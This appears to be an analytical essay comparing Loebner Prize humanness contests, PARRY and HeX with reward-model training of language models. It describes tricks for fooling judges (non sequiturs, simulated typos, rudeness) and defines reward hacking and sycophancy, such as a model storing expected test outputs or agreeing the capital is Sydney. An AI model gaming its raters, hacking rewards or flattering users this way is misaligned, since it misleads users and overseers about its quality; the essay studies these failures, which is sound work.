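# Humanness contests as an early case of optimizing outputs against fallible human judges

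## Background: contests judged by people and models trained on people's judgments

In a humanness contest, judges converse by text with hidden programs and hidden people, then say which seem human. The best known was the Loebner Prize, which ran every year from 1991 to 2019 and gave money to the programmer whose program the judges found most human-like. Many entrants improved their chances by designing their programs around how judges decide, while doing little to improve what the programs understood. The 1991 winner, for example, had a topic that made any answer acceptable.

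Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, also rely on human judgments. They pay people to choose the better of two answers, then train the model to produce more answers like the preferred ones. In both contests and model training, people judge outputs without seeing how the system produced them, and someone then changes the system to get better ratings. How similar the two are depends on who the judges were, what exactly they judged, and how the systems were changed.

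### Turing's imitation game

The contests descend from a thought experiment by the British mathematician Alan Turing. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) wanted to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he found too vague to discuss, with one that a trial could settle. He described a game in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then put a machine in the man's place and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as before. He expected that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questions. The version that later writers call the Turing test is simpler, with an interrogator who must tell one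 computer from one person.

Turing also considered the objection that an interrogator could unmask the machine by giving it arithmetic problems, since it would be too accurate. He replied that a machine built for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". An exchange earlier in the paper fits this description. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the respondent waits about thirty seconds and types 105621. This is 100 too low, but Turing does not comment on the error.

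In Turing's example, a machine plays the game better by adding slowly and making mistakes, even though this makes it a worse calculator. The interrogator treats human-looking arithmetic as a sign of a human being, so a programmer who knows this can make the machine imitate it. Turing came close to the general problem when he granted that the machine's best strategy might be something other than imitating a man. He thought a large effect of this kind was unlikely, and said he did not intend to investigate the theory of the game.

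### The Loebner Prize

In 1990 Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, agreed with the Cambridge Center for Behavioral Studies in Massachusetts to fund a contest based on Turing's test. It was first held at the Computer Museum in Boston on 8 November 1991. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber was a referee and later became one of the prize's sharpest critics. His paper *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) quotes the contest's formal purpose from the application papers: "to further the scientific understanding of complex human behavior". Loebner had broader hopes. *How to Pass the Turing Test by Cheating* (Hutchens, 1996), an entrant's account of his own programs, quotes him as expecting the contest to advance AI and measure the state of the art.

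Loebner pledged $100,000 and a gold medal for the first program whose replies nobody could tell from a person's, but nobody ever won them. He also insisted that the contest take place every year, with a smaller prize awarded each time. The prize's home page, *The Loebner Prize in Artificial Intelligence*, said the annual winner was the best of that year's entries "irrespective of how good it is in an absolute sense". The AISB, a British learned society for AI, took over running the contest in 2014. The last contest was part of a public event in September 2019 (Swansea University, *Mitsuku wins 2019 Loebner Prize and Best Overall Chatbot at AISB X*, 2019). In November 2020, the BBC's *Robot Bores* (2020) called the competition defunct.

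Turing's game ends in a single guess, right or wrong, but awarding a prize requires a ranking. The 1991 committee therefore asked each judge to rank all the hidden parties from least to most human-like, then draw a line between the supposed computers and the supposed people. Shieber reports that the prize went to the program with the highest average rank, and that the committee collected the lines only for information. Under this rule, a program could win even if every judge ranked it below every person.

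Hutchens describes the same form but says that the median rank determined the result. The two rules can pick different winners. Suppose three judges rank eight parties from 1 (least human) to 8 (most human). They place program P at 2, 2 and 8, and program Q at 3, 3 and 3. P has the higher average, 4 against 3, because it fooled one judge completely. Q has the higher median, 3 against 2. An entrant who knows that the average counts has reason to try to fool a few judges completely, while the median favours a program that does fairly well with every judge.

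The format changed repeatedly. Early contests limited each conversation to one declared topic, but from 1995 judges could talk about anything and ask trick questions. According to one judge's account in Canterbury Christ Church University's *Who's there?*, the 2014 contest had four judges and four rounds. In each round, a judge sat at a different computer and held two side-by-side conversations for twenty-five minutes, one with a program and one with a hidden person, known in these contests as a confederate. Judges ranked the programs by how human-like they seemed, and prizes ran from $4,000 for first place down to $500. At some contests, judges scored each program from one to 100. The final contest had no confederates, and visitors knew they were talking to programs.

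### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

Large language models are first trained to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, so they learn to continue text fluently rather than to answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which one such model is prompted with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and a deadline in a gambling law. After further training, a comparable model names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

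Nobody knows how to write a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. Researchers first used the method on simulated robots and video games. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) established the standard approach for language models with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. They first trained the model on written examples of good answers, and then took three steps.

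The company hired about forty contractors, who ranked several of the model's answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. Raters are people whose judgments are used to train or evaluate a model in this way.

*Reward model.* The researchers then trained a second model to predict the rankings. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r, the reward. The usual formula ties the difference between two rewards to the chance that a rater prefers the first answer:

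P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, a rater is equally likely to choose either. With a gap of one point, the chance that the rater chooses the higher-scoring answer is about 73 per cent, and with a gap of two it is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model to give higher rewards to the answers that raters chose.

In the final step, optimization, the language model writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. For InstructGPT, this step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. The language model therefore adapts to the reward model's prediction of how human raters would judge its answers.

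Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for straying too far from the starting model. The exact best solution then makes each answer's new probability proportional to its old probability multiplied by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β is the weight of the penalty. If two answers were equally likely at the start and one scores a point higher, that answer ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as likely when β is 0.1. The effect is the same whether the extra point reflects a better answer or a mistake by the reward model. Developers can adjust the optimization pressure, meaning how strongly the process favours outputs with a higher score, by changing β.

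Ouyang and colleagues stated that the procedure trains the model to follow the preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and the researchers themselves. They could also collect new comparisons of the improved model's outputs, fit a new reward model to them and optimize again.

Human comparisons are now one training signal among several. Lambert calls RLHF just one piece of post-training, the stage that follows next-word prediction. Many developers have a language model do the comparing, partly because it is cheaper. Lambert puts a single human comparison at a dollar or more and a strong model's at less than a cent. Anthropic was early to use a model this way, with Constitutional AI, in which a model chooses the better of two answers according to written principles. Where a task has a checkable result, developers can check it instead of relying on opinion. *RubricHub* (2026),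 a paper about a training dataset, gives the standard examples of running tests on code and comparing an answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution.

Rubrics are an intermediate approach. A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt. A model marks each criterion separately, and a program combines the marks into a reward. Lambert reprints a rubric for a request to suggest museum exhibits, whose criteria include naming exactly five artefacts and, much more subjectively, conveying intrigue. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that extending training to open-ended tasks in this way makes it depend strongly on the quality of the verifier. Grading models also have biases, including a preference for their own answers. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human judgments are noisy but have little systematic bias, while model judgments are less noisy but more systematically biased.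 The humanness contests are most directly relevant to the human judgments used in training.

### Scores, targets and Goodhart's law

The *judged score* is the number or ranking that judges' verdicts produce, such as an average rank in the Loebner Prize. The *target* is what the people who set up the score wanted it to track. For example, a firm that asks raters to compare answers to medical questions wants correct and useful advice. A *heuristic* is a shortcut a judge uses instead of checking the target directly, such as concluding from the typo "teh" that a person is typing.

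*Specification gaming* means satisfying the letter of a scoring rule while missing its purpose. When the rule is a training reward, researchers also call this reward hacking. It can happen without fooling a human judge. For example, a model that earns reward for every test its code passes may learn to store the expected outputs and print them. In *rater exploitation*, outputs come to look better to a human judge without being better. Lambert mentions wordy, confident answers that score well but help no more than plainer ones. *Sycophancy* means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. For example, a model correctly gives Canberra as the capital of Australia, the user insists on Sydney, and the model apologizes and agrees. Models trained on approval learn to agree, so sycophancy is a case of rater exploitation when the user who enjoys the agreement also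 rates the answers.

Even sensible judges can be misled. Typing errors are good evidence of a person until someone programs a machine to make them. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a statistical regularity tends to break down once people rely on it to control something. Lambert describes a pattern in which training against a reward model at first improves the answers by any standard, but past some point the reward keeps rising while the quality users care about declines. He distinguishes this from overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does badly on new ones. Here the model earns higher reward on new examples too, but the reward is a flawed measure of quality.

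### Five questions for every case

Contest programs and trained models differ in so many ways that a loose comparison can make them look as similar or as different as the writer likes. Asking the same five questions about every case prevents this.

1. Who judges? Psychiatrists, passers-by and paid contractors bring different heuristics.
2. What do they score? A verdict on who seems human invites different tricks from a verdict on which answer is better.
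3. Who searches for better outputs? It may be a programmer with a hunch or an algorithm that makes many thousands of small adjustments.
4. What can that search see? A number after every attempt exposes weaknesses that one result a year would never reveal.
5. What did the organizers or developers want? Without an answer, nobody can say that a high score missed the point.

In Turing's game, an average interrogator is the judge, and the score is how often that interrogator decides wrongly. The programmer searches for a machine that scores well. Turing did not specify what the programmer may see, but his remark that the machine would deliberately make arithmetic mistakes assumes a programmer who knows what mistakes an interrogator expects from a person. He wanted the game to test understanding, and compared it to an oral examination, which examiners use to discover whether a candidate understands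 a subject or has "learnt it parrot fashion". He was relying on the interrogator's follow-up questions to make the score reflect understanding.

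## The 1991 Loebner winner, whose topic excused any answer

The organizers of the first Loebner contest knew that no program could hold an ordinary conversation for long. The prize committee, which included the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, spent almost two years working out rules that would give the programs a chance. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who directed the contest and whose account of it opens *Parsing the Turing Test* by Epstein, Roberts and Beber (2009), says the committee "took great pains to protect the computers". One entrant, Joseph Weintraub, took better advantage of these rules than the others.

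### Rules that protected the programs

The committee restricted the conversations in two ways. Judges had to keep to the topic posted at each terminal, which the program's author had chosen, and they had to talk as they would to another person, without "trickery or guile". Shieber reports that the second rule was unclear. Someone suggested allowing whatever a judge might say to a stranger in the next seat on a plane. By that standard a judge could ask whether Washington has any zoos, but not whether Washington is bigger than a breadbasket. The topic rule was just as unclear. One judge asked Cynthia Clay, a confederate whose topic was Shakespeare, why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson". While the referees behind her worried whether the question was allowed, she typed "His brooding" and went back to Shakespeare.

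The committee wanted judges who knew nothing about computer science. It advertised in newspapers for people who could type, and the ten it picked included an auto mechanic and a hypnotist. At their interviews, applicants chatted with ELIZA, a program Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to imitate a therapist, largely by turning people's statements into questions. Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, reports that more than half took ELIZA for a person, although it ran on a laptop with no wires attached.

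The organizers planned ten terminals, for six programs and four confederates. On the day, rented computers failed, and the only confederates who could take part were Clay and Lisette Gozo, whose topic was women's clothing. The organizers also had to shorten the conversations, to about seven minutes by Shieber's account and about thirteen by Epstein's. The programs' topics were burgundy wines, dry martinis, small talk, problems in relationships, second-grade school subjects and "whimsical conversation".

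When the judges ranked the eight terminals and drew their dividing lines, they knew that at least two were programs and at least two were people. The committee had agreed that a program would pass the test if its median rank equaled or exceeded that of a human confederate.

### What the judges decided

No program passed. Both confederates ranked above all six programs, and the whimsical program came third. Weintraub, a computer consultant from Queens, New York, won $1,500 for it.

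The dividing lines were more surprising, with five of the ten judges placing Weintraub's program among the people. Two did the same with the program about relationships, and one with the program that posed as a seven-year-old. The judges therefore made eight errors in sixty verdicts on programs, or 13 per cent. Most of the errors involved Weintraub's program, and the other five programs together fooled a judge only three times in fifty.

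The judges were no better at recognizing people. Three of them took Clay for a program, so 15 per cent of the twenty verdicts on confederates were wrong. One explained that no human would know that much about Shakespeare. Clay quoted long passages word for word, and her messages appeared all at once instead of letter by letter, which Epstein thinks also suggested a machine. Judges who reason this way would have ranked a program lower for showing real knowledge of Shakespeare.

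Spectators followed the conversations on large screens, and 77 of them filled in forms of their own. They also ranked Weintraub's program third, but only five took it for a person. Epstein suggested this was because spectators could discuss what they saw, while each judge had to decide alone. Expertise in computer science made no difference to the spectators' results.

### Why a nonsensical answer did no harm

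Weintraub had the idea for his program, PC Therapist, in 1986 while playing with ELIZA, which he found repetitive. According to Discover (1992), the program identified the parts of speech in a sentence, picked out a word or two and answered from a large store of remarks, some only loosely connected. It also saved what people typed and reused it later.

The conversation with the sixth judge was typical. The judge described the weather, and the program replied with a joke about the rat race and a remark that whimsy can be flimsy. The judge said the question made no sense and mentioned the whimsy of poets. The program put "How do you know" in front of that whole message, changed "I" to "you" and sent it back. When the judge asked "Are you repeating me just for laughs?", the program apologized and blamed a lost electronic organizer.

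With most topics, this exchange would have given the program away. The program on dry martinis could not say what goes into gin, and it ended up giving the same evasive answer twice. The program imitating a seven-year-old schoolgirl should have had an easier time, because people expect little knowledge from a child, but her age could not excuse an irrelevant reply. When the judge Rose-Ann San Martino asked what she was learning in school, the program answered, "As I said -- Hello I'm Lori". San Martino told Seibel that this was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program".

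Weintraub's topic was whimsical conversation. Shieber points out that this is a style, not a subject, and that the program's version of it was mostly a series of non sequiturs. An irrelevant reply was therefore on topic, and if a reply happened to fit, the judge could credit it to a witty person.

At the press conference, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have unmasked his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later, or asking the same question many times. Both tricks broke the rule against guile, and the referees had discussed the first one the night before. No permitted question had an answer that would count as wrong, but judges could still form an impression, and half of them correctly decided that they were talking to a machine. One typed that PacMan had been more intellectually exciting.

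The topic was probably not the only reason for the win. Epstein also credits the program's typing, which imitated human rhythms, mistakes and corrections. The committee had argued for months about whether to allow such simulation, which Weizenbaum thought trivial and irrelevant, before leaving the choice to the programmers. Another entrant also simulated human typing, but so clumsily that, according to Epstein, it instantly gave the program away.

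Later contests also suggest that Weintraub could win without the whimsical label. In 1992 the committee favoured programs with clear subjects, and he won again with the topic "men vs. women". Teacher Magazine's *Answers* (1994) records a third straight win, with "Liberal or Conservative", when one judge rated his program more human than two of the people. Shieber says the 1992 entry kept the previous year's strategy. If so, an evasive manner and convincing typing were enough to beat the few programs that entered, though they may not have fooled as many judges as in 1991.

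### PARRY and its paranoid persona

Shieber calls Weintraub's strategy "parry's finesse", after PARRY, a program that the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby built at Stanford University around 1970. PARRY simulated a paranoid patient in a psychiatric interview, and Colby meant it as a theory of how paranoid thinking works. Colby also co-wrote the program on relationships entered in the 1991 contest.

*Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (Colby and Hilf, 1972) describes how PARRY worked. The program compared each of the interviewer's sentences with stored patterns and classed it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It kept three numbers, for fear, anger and mistrust. An insult raised anger, a physical threat raised fear, and mistrust rose with both. Friendly or neutral remarks lowered the numbers. PARRY then chose a reply from prewritten lists according to the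 class of the remark, the topic and the three numbers. If it recognized nothing, it asked what the interviewer meant, continued the current topic or raised a new one, any of which would look like suspicion or evasion in a paranoid patient.

In the first formal test, described in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (Colby, Hilf and colleagues, 1971), eight psychiatrists each interviewed a real patient and PARRY by teletype, without knowing that a simulation was involved. They rated how paranoid each reply was on a scale from 0 to 9 and explained their ratings aloud. One of them asked PARRY whether it had been trying to avoid the underworld, and it answered "No one has any power over gangsters". The psychiatrist noticed the non sequitur but thought the patient might have become too defensive to answer directly. He rated that reply 2 and left his overall rating of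 the patient at 9, the maximum. With an earlier version of PARRY, three clinicians attributed its irrelevant answers to brain damage.

In the better-known experiment that followed, Colby and Hilf sent transcripts of the interviews to 100 other psychiatrists, told them that one of each pair was with a computer, and asked which. Of the 41 who answered, 21 were right. The researchers repeated the test with 100 computer scientists, and 32 of the 67 who answered were right. Both groups did about as well as chance. But they could not ask any questions themselves, and the psychiatrists who had done the interviews had not been looking for a machine. Colby and Hilf admitted that the program would fail if expert judges who knew about it did the interviewing.

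Weizenbaum mocked the result in a 1974 letter to a computing journal. He announced his own model of a mental disorder, childhood autism, which ran on a typewriter with no computer attached. He said it responded just as patients do, by not responding at all. The joke depends on a crude picture of autism, but his point about the test is fair. If the imitated person is expected not to answer, failing to answer looks like successful imitation.

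Colby's group had already produced evidence for that point. *Multidimensional Analysis in Evaluating a Simulation of Paranoid Thought* (Colby and Hilf, 1973) describes RANDOM-PARRY, a version that gave PARRY's replies at random whatever the interviewer typed. Colby and Hilf paired its interviews with patients' interviews and asked psychiatrists which was the machine. Of the 69 who answered, 34 were right, and RANDOM-PARRY did as well as the version that tried to interpret the questions.

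When psychiatrists rated particular qualities instead, they gave RANDOM-PARRY an average of 2.83 for failing to understand language, against 0.51 for the patients, and also rated it much higher for bizarreness and disordered thought. The original PARRY's ratings fell between those of the patients and the random version. Colby and Hilf concluded that model-builders learn very little from asking which is the machine, because the answer doesn't show them what to fix.

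Weizenbaum's parody is a good objection to the yes-or-no test, but the 1971 test also shows that it is a weaker objection to PARRY as a model. Colby's group had built a strong version of PARRY, with delusions about the Mafia, and a milder one that was only suspicious. Eleven of the 17 psychiatrists who compared the strong version with a patient rated the program more paranoid, while 18 of the 24 who compared the mild version with a patient rated the patient more paranoid. Their ratings reflected changes that Colby's group had made on purpose, whereas a silent typewriter has nothing to adjust.

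Colby and colleagues remarked in 1971 that, in informal trials, ordinary judges could not tell a person who was joking around from a program with little grasp of language. Weintraub's entry exploited this confusion, since judges could mistake its poor grasp of language for joking. Eugene Goostman, a later program, posed as a teenage boy, which was a milder excuse for poor answers.

### Whether Weintraub gamed the contest

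Shieber thought the scoring might explain one or two of the eight errors. An equipment failure had left exactly two confederates, and the judges had been told to mark at least two terminals as human. Any judge who marked a confederate as a program therefore had to mark a program as human.

Epstein replied that two judges had ignored the instruction and put only one terminal on the human side. By his count, only two judges had mistaken a confederate for a computer, so the rule could have forced at most two errors. He added that three of the five judges who took Weintraub's program for a person had also ranked it above one or both confederates, which the rule did not require. Shieber answered that two forced errors were exactly what he had claimed, and that parry's finesse explained the high rankings. They hardly disagree on the numbers. Even if both forced errors involved Weintraub's program,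 three judges still took it for a person without being forced to by the rule.

Epstein conceded in his own account that the program may have won "for the wrong reasons", since people give jesters great latitude, as they do young children and absent-minded professors. The committee discussed this with considerable concern before deciding to favour clear subjects the next year. This is good evidence of specification gaming, because the people who had written the rules thought the program might have won in a way they did not intend, and changed what they would accept.

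Shieber argues that the contest never had a clear purpose, so it is harder to say which purpose the program missed. Dennett, who chaired the committee from the second contest, suggested to Shieber that the contest would teach little about AI for a long time but something about social psychology. By that standard the program succeeded, because it showed how charitable judges are to a jester. But Loebner wanted to measure progress in AI, and in a 2003 letter to Salon he still defended the test as "one measure of intelligence". For that purpose, a loophole that rewards nonsense is a serious defect.

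Shieber thought Weintraub had found a loophole, exploited it elegantly and "heartily deserved to win". That praise is consistent with calling the win gaming, because the fault lay with the rules. They barred the judges from using guile, their best means of checking, and Dennett himself had warned in 1985 that limiting judges' questions leads people to overestimate programs.

Weintraub had no past verdicts or transcripts to study, only the rules, because there had been no earlier contest. His program was also older than the prize. Choosing a two-word label for his topic did the most to exploit the contest, and he could do that by reading the rules and thinking about how people treat a joker.

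### Springs and airfoils

Shieber's broader complaint was about holding the contest every year. He compared the contest with the Kremer prize, which a British industrialist set up in 1959 for the first human-powered aircraft to fly a half-mile figure of eight. The Gossamer Condor won it in 1977. Shieber thought that prize worked because its goal was clear and the task lay just beyond existing technology. The science was already known, and the remaining work was difficult engineering.

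Shieber then imagined a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492, in Leonardo da Vinci's time. Like Loebner's prize, it must be awarded every year, and it goes to whoever gets highest off the ground. A clever man wins the first contest with big springs on his shoes. Nobody can invent the airfoil, the wing shape that makes flight possible, in the twelve months before the next contest, so every sensible competitor builds bigger springs. After twenty-five years, the head of the committee announces that human-powered flight has made little progress, much as Epstein concluded after the 1991 contest that there had been little progress since ELIZA. In Shieber's story, anatomy and the study of birds have advanced a great deal, but those advances don't yet help anyone get higher.

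He thought better rules would not solve this, because any test easy enough for current programs would be so narrow that entrants would do better with tricks than with science. As evidence, he cited the Message Understanding Conferences, a more serious competition in which research groups tested language-processing systems every year on a restricted task. Over several years, the entrants had moved towards less sophisticated methods, such as spotting keywords. He proposed awarding the prize money only occasionally, for a discovery that experts judged important, even if it did not improve a program's chances in a Turing test.

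Loebner replied in *Why a Loebner Prize* that he insisted on a contest every year precisely because people lacked time to study airfoils. There would always be another contest, so they could plan for the long term. He argued that entrants also needed to know they were competing with each other and not with someone's idea of a perfect program. He was not worried that early winners were primitive, because their weaknesses would encourage others to enter. He also cited Mozart's 1781 complaint about what the mail coach had done to his backside. If people had once tried hard to fly with springs, Loebner wrote, they might have understood stress and strain sooner and built more comfortable coaches.

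The second answer is reasonable because research often has unexpected benefits, but it gives no reason to expect more of them from springs than from anything else. The first answer does not meet the objection, because an annual contest gives a patient researcher time but no money for the years before the airfoil flies, while the spring-builder can win a prize every year. Only the $100,000 grand prize rewarded the long project, and no program of the period was close to winning it.

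The early entries fit Shieber's account better than Loebner's. The Computer Museum boasted of more than 130 requests for application materials in 1991, but Epstein told Discover that he received few programs beyond the six he accepted. Doug Lenat, who was leading a ten-year project to give a computer common sense, told the magazine that his team would expect to win if it entered, but he saw little value in a restricted test. The number of programs fell from six in 1991 to three in 1992.

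## HeX, the 1996 winner, built in a month from past transcripts

When Weintraub entered the first contest, he had to guess how judges would behave. By 1996, entrants could read the conversations from five contests. Jason Hutchens of the University of Western Australia obtained all of them before designing his program, HeX, which won that year's prize.

Hutchens thought the contest was badly designed and set out to prove it by winning with a program built in a month. He gave himself from 1 to 29 February 1996 to do everything from analysis to debugging, and resolved to read no books on the subject, or even on English grammar, before the deadline. Weintraub had spent five years on his program, PC Therapist, and Robby Garner, another regular entrant, had been writing conversation programs for fifteen. If he could beat such rivals that fast, Hutchens argued, "there is something wrong with the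 way the contest is structured".

### The 1995 contest and Whalen's janitor

The newest transcripts came from the 1995 contest, the first without restrictions on what judges could say. All the judges worked in the computer industry, most as journalists, so they knew how to trip up a program. Hutchens reports that the programs did considerably worse than in earlier years. He blames both the open rules and the expert judges, but because both applied in the same contest, nobody can tell how much each one mattered.

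One judge asked PC Therapist who Muddy Waters was, and the program replied with a joke about drinking water and walking everywhere. Garner's program, FRED, moved from the band Nine Inch Nails to Star Trek. When the judge pointed out that a human in the contest was supposed to be trying to sound human, FRED answered "Yes."

PC Therapist won despite these failures, because the prize went to the best-ranked program even if every program did badly. Thomas Whalen came second. His system, TIPS, answered plain-English questions about a particular subject, and it had won in 1994, when entrants could still choose their topic. For the open contest, he wrote a character called Joe the Janitor. Joe could barely read, so he knew nothing from books or newspapers, and he worked nights, so he missed prime-time television. His boss suspected him of stealing a radio from a laboratory and was about to fire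 him. Whalen had written answers to questions about this story and hoped judges would ask them.

*Turing Test and Conversation* (Saygın, 1999) reprints some of the results. One judge followed the story and asked why the boss was angry and whether Joe belonged to a union. The program explained about the radio and said a union would be no use because the university would make up some other excuse to fire him. Another judge asked what NATO stood for, what Joe's name was and what Mark Twain's real first name was. The program could not answer the first two questions and replied "Huh?" to the third. Joe's poor education could explain why he did not know what NATO stood for, but not why he did not know his own name.

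The judge who followed Joe's story had received an even stranger reply earlier in the conversation. The program complained of a bad stomach, and the judge asked whether it was taking Pepto, a stomach remedy. The program replied that it had never stolen anything, probably because the word "taking" triggered an answer about the theft.

Whalen won in 1994 but otherwise kept finishing behind Weintraub. He blamed this on his refusal to use non sequiturs, which Weintraub's program produced constantly.

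### What Hutchens inferred about judges

Whalen wrote an account of his defeat, and Hutchens studied it closely. Whalen had expected judges to talk as strangers do, about names, homes and the weather, but they were trying to catch a machine and said things nobody would say to a stranger. They preferred their own topics to any the program raised. They disliked "I don't know" but did not mind non sequiturs. They agreed that Whalen's program had the clearest personality, but this did not persuade them that it was the most human.

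Hutchens found from his own reading of the transcripts that the biggest giveaway was a program repeating itself word for word. Kevin Warwick, who organized the 2008 contest, similarly advised Lafsky, in *How Can You Tell If Your IM Buddy Is Really a Machine?*, to ask the same question twice and see whether the answer is identical. Hutchens also found that longer replies seemed more human than curt ones. People who rate language models often prefer longer answers too.

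He noticed that judges' questions followed a few patterns. Nearly all ended with a question mark, most began with a word such as "what" or "where", and most concerned either the judge or the program. A program could therefore copy a phrase from a question into a prepared sentence without understanding it. Asked "What is a glooble?", it could answer "I don't know what a glooble is". This admits ignorance, as Joe did, but it is longer, looks attentive and changes with every question.

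The advice to be rude came from Charles Platt, a confederate in the 1994 contest, whom the judges had found the most human. Platt wrote in Wired that he had been irritable, obnoxious and openly rude, and he thought this was why he had done so well. Saygın later found better evidence for this explanation than Platt's account of his own success. She asked about eighty people to read excerpts from conversations with programs. Half knew from the start that one party was a program, and the other half learned this only after a first reading. About nine in ten thought the program in one excerpt displayed emotion. Of the readers who knew from the start, 78 per cent called its behaviour human-like, as did 98 per cent of the others.

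Saygın's results also limit the advice about length. When a program gave an encyclopaedic answer with more information than requested, only 15 per cent of the readers who knew from the start and 10 per cent of the others found it human-like. Long replies probably help when they are chatty but hurt when they contain too much information.

### How HeX chose a reply

HeX read a judge's message one sentence at a time and tried a series of ways to answer it. Hutchens listed them in this order:

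1. HeX looked for keywords and searched a database of prewritten replies, leaving out any it had already used. The database covered the small talk that many judges began with, and leaving out used replies prevented word-for-word repetition.
2. If nothing matched, HeX checked for common traps, such as arithmetic problems and made-up words, and answered with a joke. This was for judges who were trying to expose a machine. Warwick told Lafsky that people assume anything with a sense of humour can't be a machine.
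3. Next, it tried text from MegaHAL, another of Hutchens's programs, which strings words together from statistics about which words follow which. HeX used the result only if it met certain conditions, such as containing at least two keywords. This could make a reply to an unexpected remark look relevant.
4. If that failed, HeX put the judge's own words into one of hundreds of templates. The result was a non sequitur, which judges tolerated better than "I don't know".
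5. After replying, HeX sometimes raised a new subject for which Hutchens had written answers. He included this step even though Whalen had found judges reluctant to follow a program's lead.
6. If the judge typed nothing, HeX joked about the silence. A judge who paused, on purpose or not, therefore still got a reaction.
7. If every other method failed, HeX accused the judge of bad grammar or something similar. This blamed the judge for the misunderstanding, and it fitted Platt's advice about rudeness.
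8. When HeX had used up its complaints, it printed whatever MegaHAL produced. Even nonsense was safer than repeating a line.

Only the first two steps depended on Hutchens anticipating what the judge would say. The others gave HeX something to say when it had no answer.

Hutchens based the character on himself so that the prewritten lines would sound like one person. Judges could watch each message appear as the other party typed it, so he also simulated typing speed, pauses for thought and typing errors. He disliked having to do this because he thought Turing had intended judges to rely only on the words.

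In a sample conversation, the program introduced itself as Jason, or Jas for short. The user said he was feeling great, and HeX replied, "If you are feeling great, it's your business, mate!" This looks like a template with the user's phrase inserted. When the user complained that this wasn't nice, HeX agreed and added "but who cares?" The user said he cared and asked where HeX came from. HeX said it cared too, then gave a prewritten answer about Perth and the shock of arriving in freezing weather. Hutchens had evidently written it for a judge in New York. HeX later called the user a "Yank", and when he objected, it said Australians use the word affectionately. It didn't answer when the user asked what it did for a living, and when he asked why, it replied, "Does there have to be a reason?"

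HeX's rudeness hides most of the places where its replies here don't fit together. The remark about feeling great is a poor answer, but a flippant person might make it, and refusing to name a job saved Hutchens from writing more about one. He reports that HeX even fooled several PhD students who knew it was a program.

### What HeX's win proved

*Machine Language* (Salon, 1997) describes the contest held in New York in April 1996, as told by its only confederate, a woman. Five judges talked to six terminals, five of them running programs, and ranked them from one (most human) to six. HeX won, though its conversations were not always smooth. When it asked about one judge's job, the judge listed thinking, research and love, among other things. HeX questioned whether the judge ever thought, then said that it felt like the judge itself, and the judge typed "HUh?"

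By the standard Hutchens had set himself, the win was strong evidence against the contest. But he had written MegaHAL, which he called the most complicated module in HeX, before the month began, and he had five years of transcripts showing which tricks had failed. The win shows that a month of work on tricks was enough to beat the other entrants. It does not show that tricks beat understanding, since Hutchens thought the entrants were no more capable than the programs of thirty years earlier.

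Hutchens expected no serious researchers to enter. Loebner now required the grand prize winner to handle sound and pictures as well as text, which was far beyond any program of the time, so the main incentive was effectively gone. Hutchens and Alder add in *Introducing MegaHAL* that the $2,000 annual prize was too small to attract research groups.

### Whether judges really prefer a non sequitur

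Experiments show that irrelevant replies usually make a program look less human, although Whalen and Hutchens both believed that a non sequitur was safer than admitting ignorance. Saygın found that when a program's replies were plainly irrelevant, only 12 per cent of the readers who knew from the start that a computer was involved, and 5 per cent of the others, called it human-like. *Cooperation in Online Conversations* (Jacquet, Baratgin and Jamet, 2019) reports live text conversations modelled on the Turing test, in which irrelevant replies slowed people's responses and made the other party seem less human. Replies that gave too little information had a weaker effect, and only on men.

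Contest programs, however, rarely had a relevant reply available. Programmers had to choose between an irrelevant answer and an admission of ignorance, and neither experiment compared those two. For Weintraub to finish above Whalen, a non sequitur only had to do less damage than "I don't know". An excerpt from one of Weintraub's programs in Saygın's survey shows how this could happen. Most readers noticed that its replies were irrelevant, but only about half thought they revealed it as a program, compared with nearly 80 per cent for the plainly irrelevant program. Saygın thinks that the whimsical manner of Weintraub's program softened the effect.

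An exchange in the 2008 contest suggests that admitting ignorance can make a person seem like a machine. A judge from the London Times asked one hidden party about Sarah Palin, then running for US vice president. The reply was "Sorry don't know her", and the judge decided this was the machine. According to Lafsky, it was a French librarian who had never heard of Palin.

Whalen worked hard to keep his character consistent, but that may not count for much with judges. Science Trends' *Judging Partner Identity In A Turing Test* describes an experiment with Loebner transcripts altered so that one party used earlier parts of the conversation either correctly or with mistakes. The mistakes made no difference to how human that party seemed. A mistake about something said earlier is a smaller fault than not knowing one's own name, so the experiment does not show that judges would forgive Joe's worst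 answers.

Judges also differ in how hard they try to catch a program. The confederate who wrote for Salon returned as a judge in 1997, after Loebner assured her that she needed no technical knowledge. Another judge was pleased with his or her trick question, which asked whether each party had learned to drive with a stick shift or an automatic. The Salon writer did not want to trick the programs, and she grew fond of one, Garner's Barry Defacto, after it offered her a "long-term conversation" in a sentence that made little sense. But she did not find it the most convincing, so an irrelevant reply can charm a judge without persuading her that a human wrote it.

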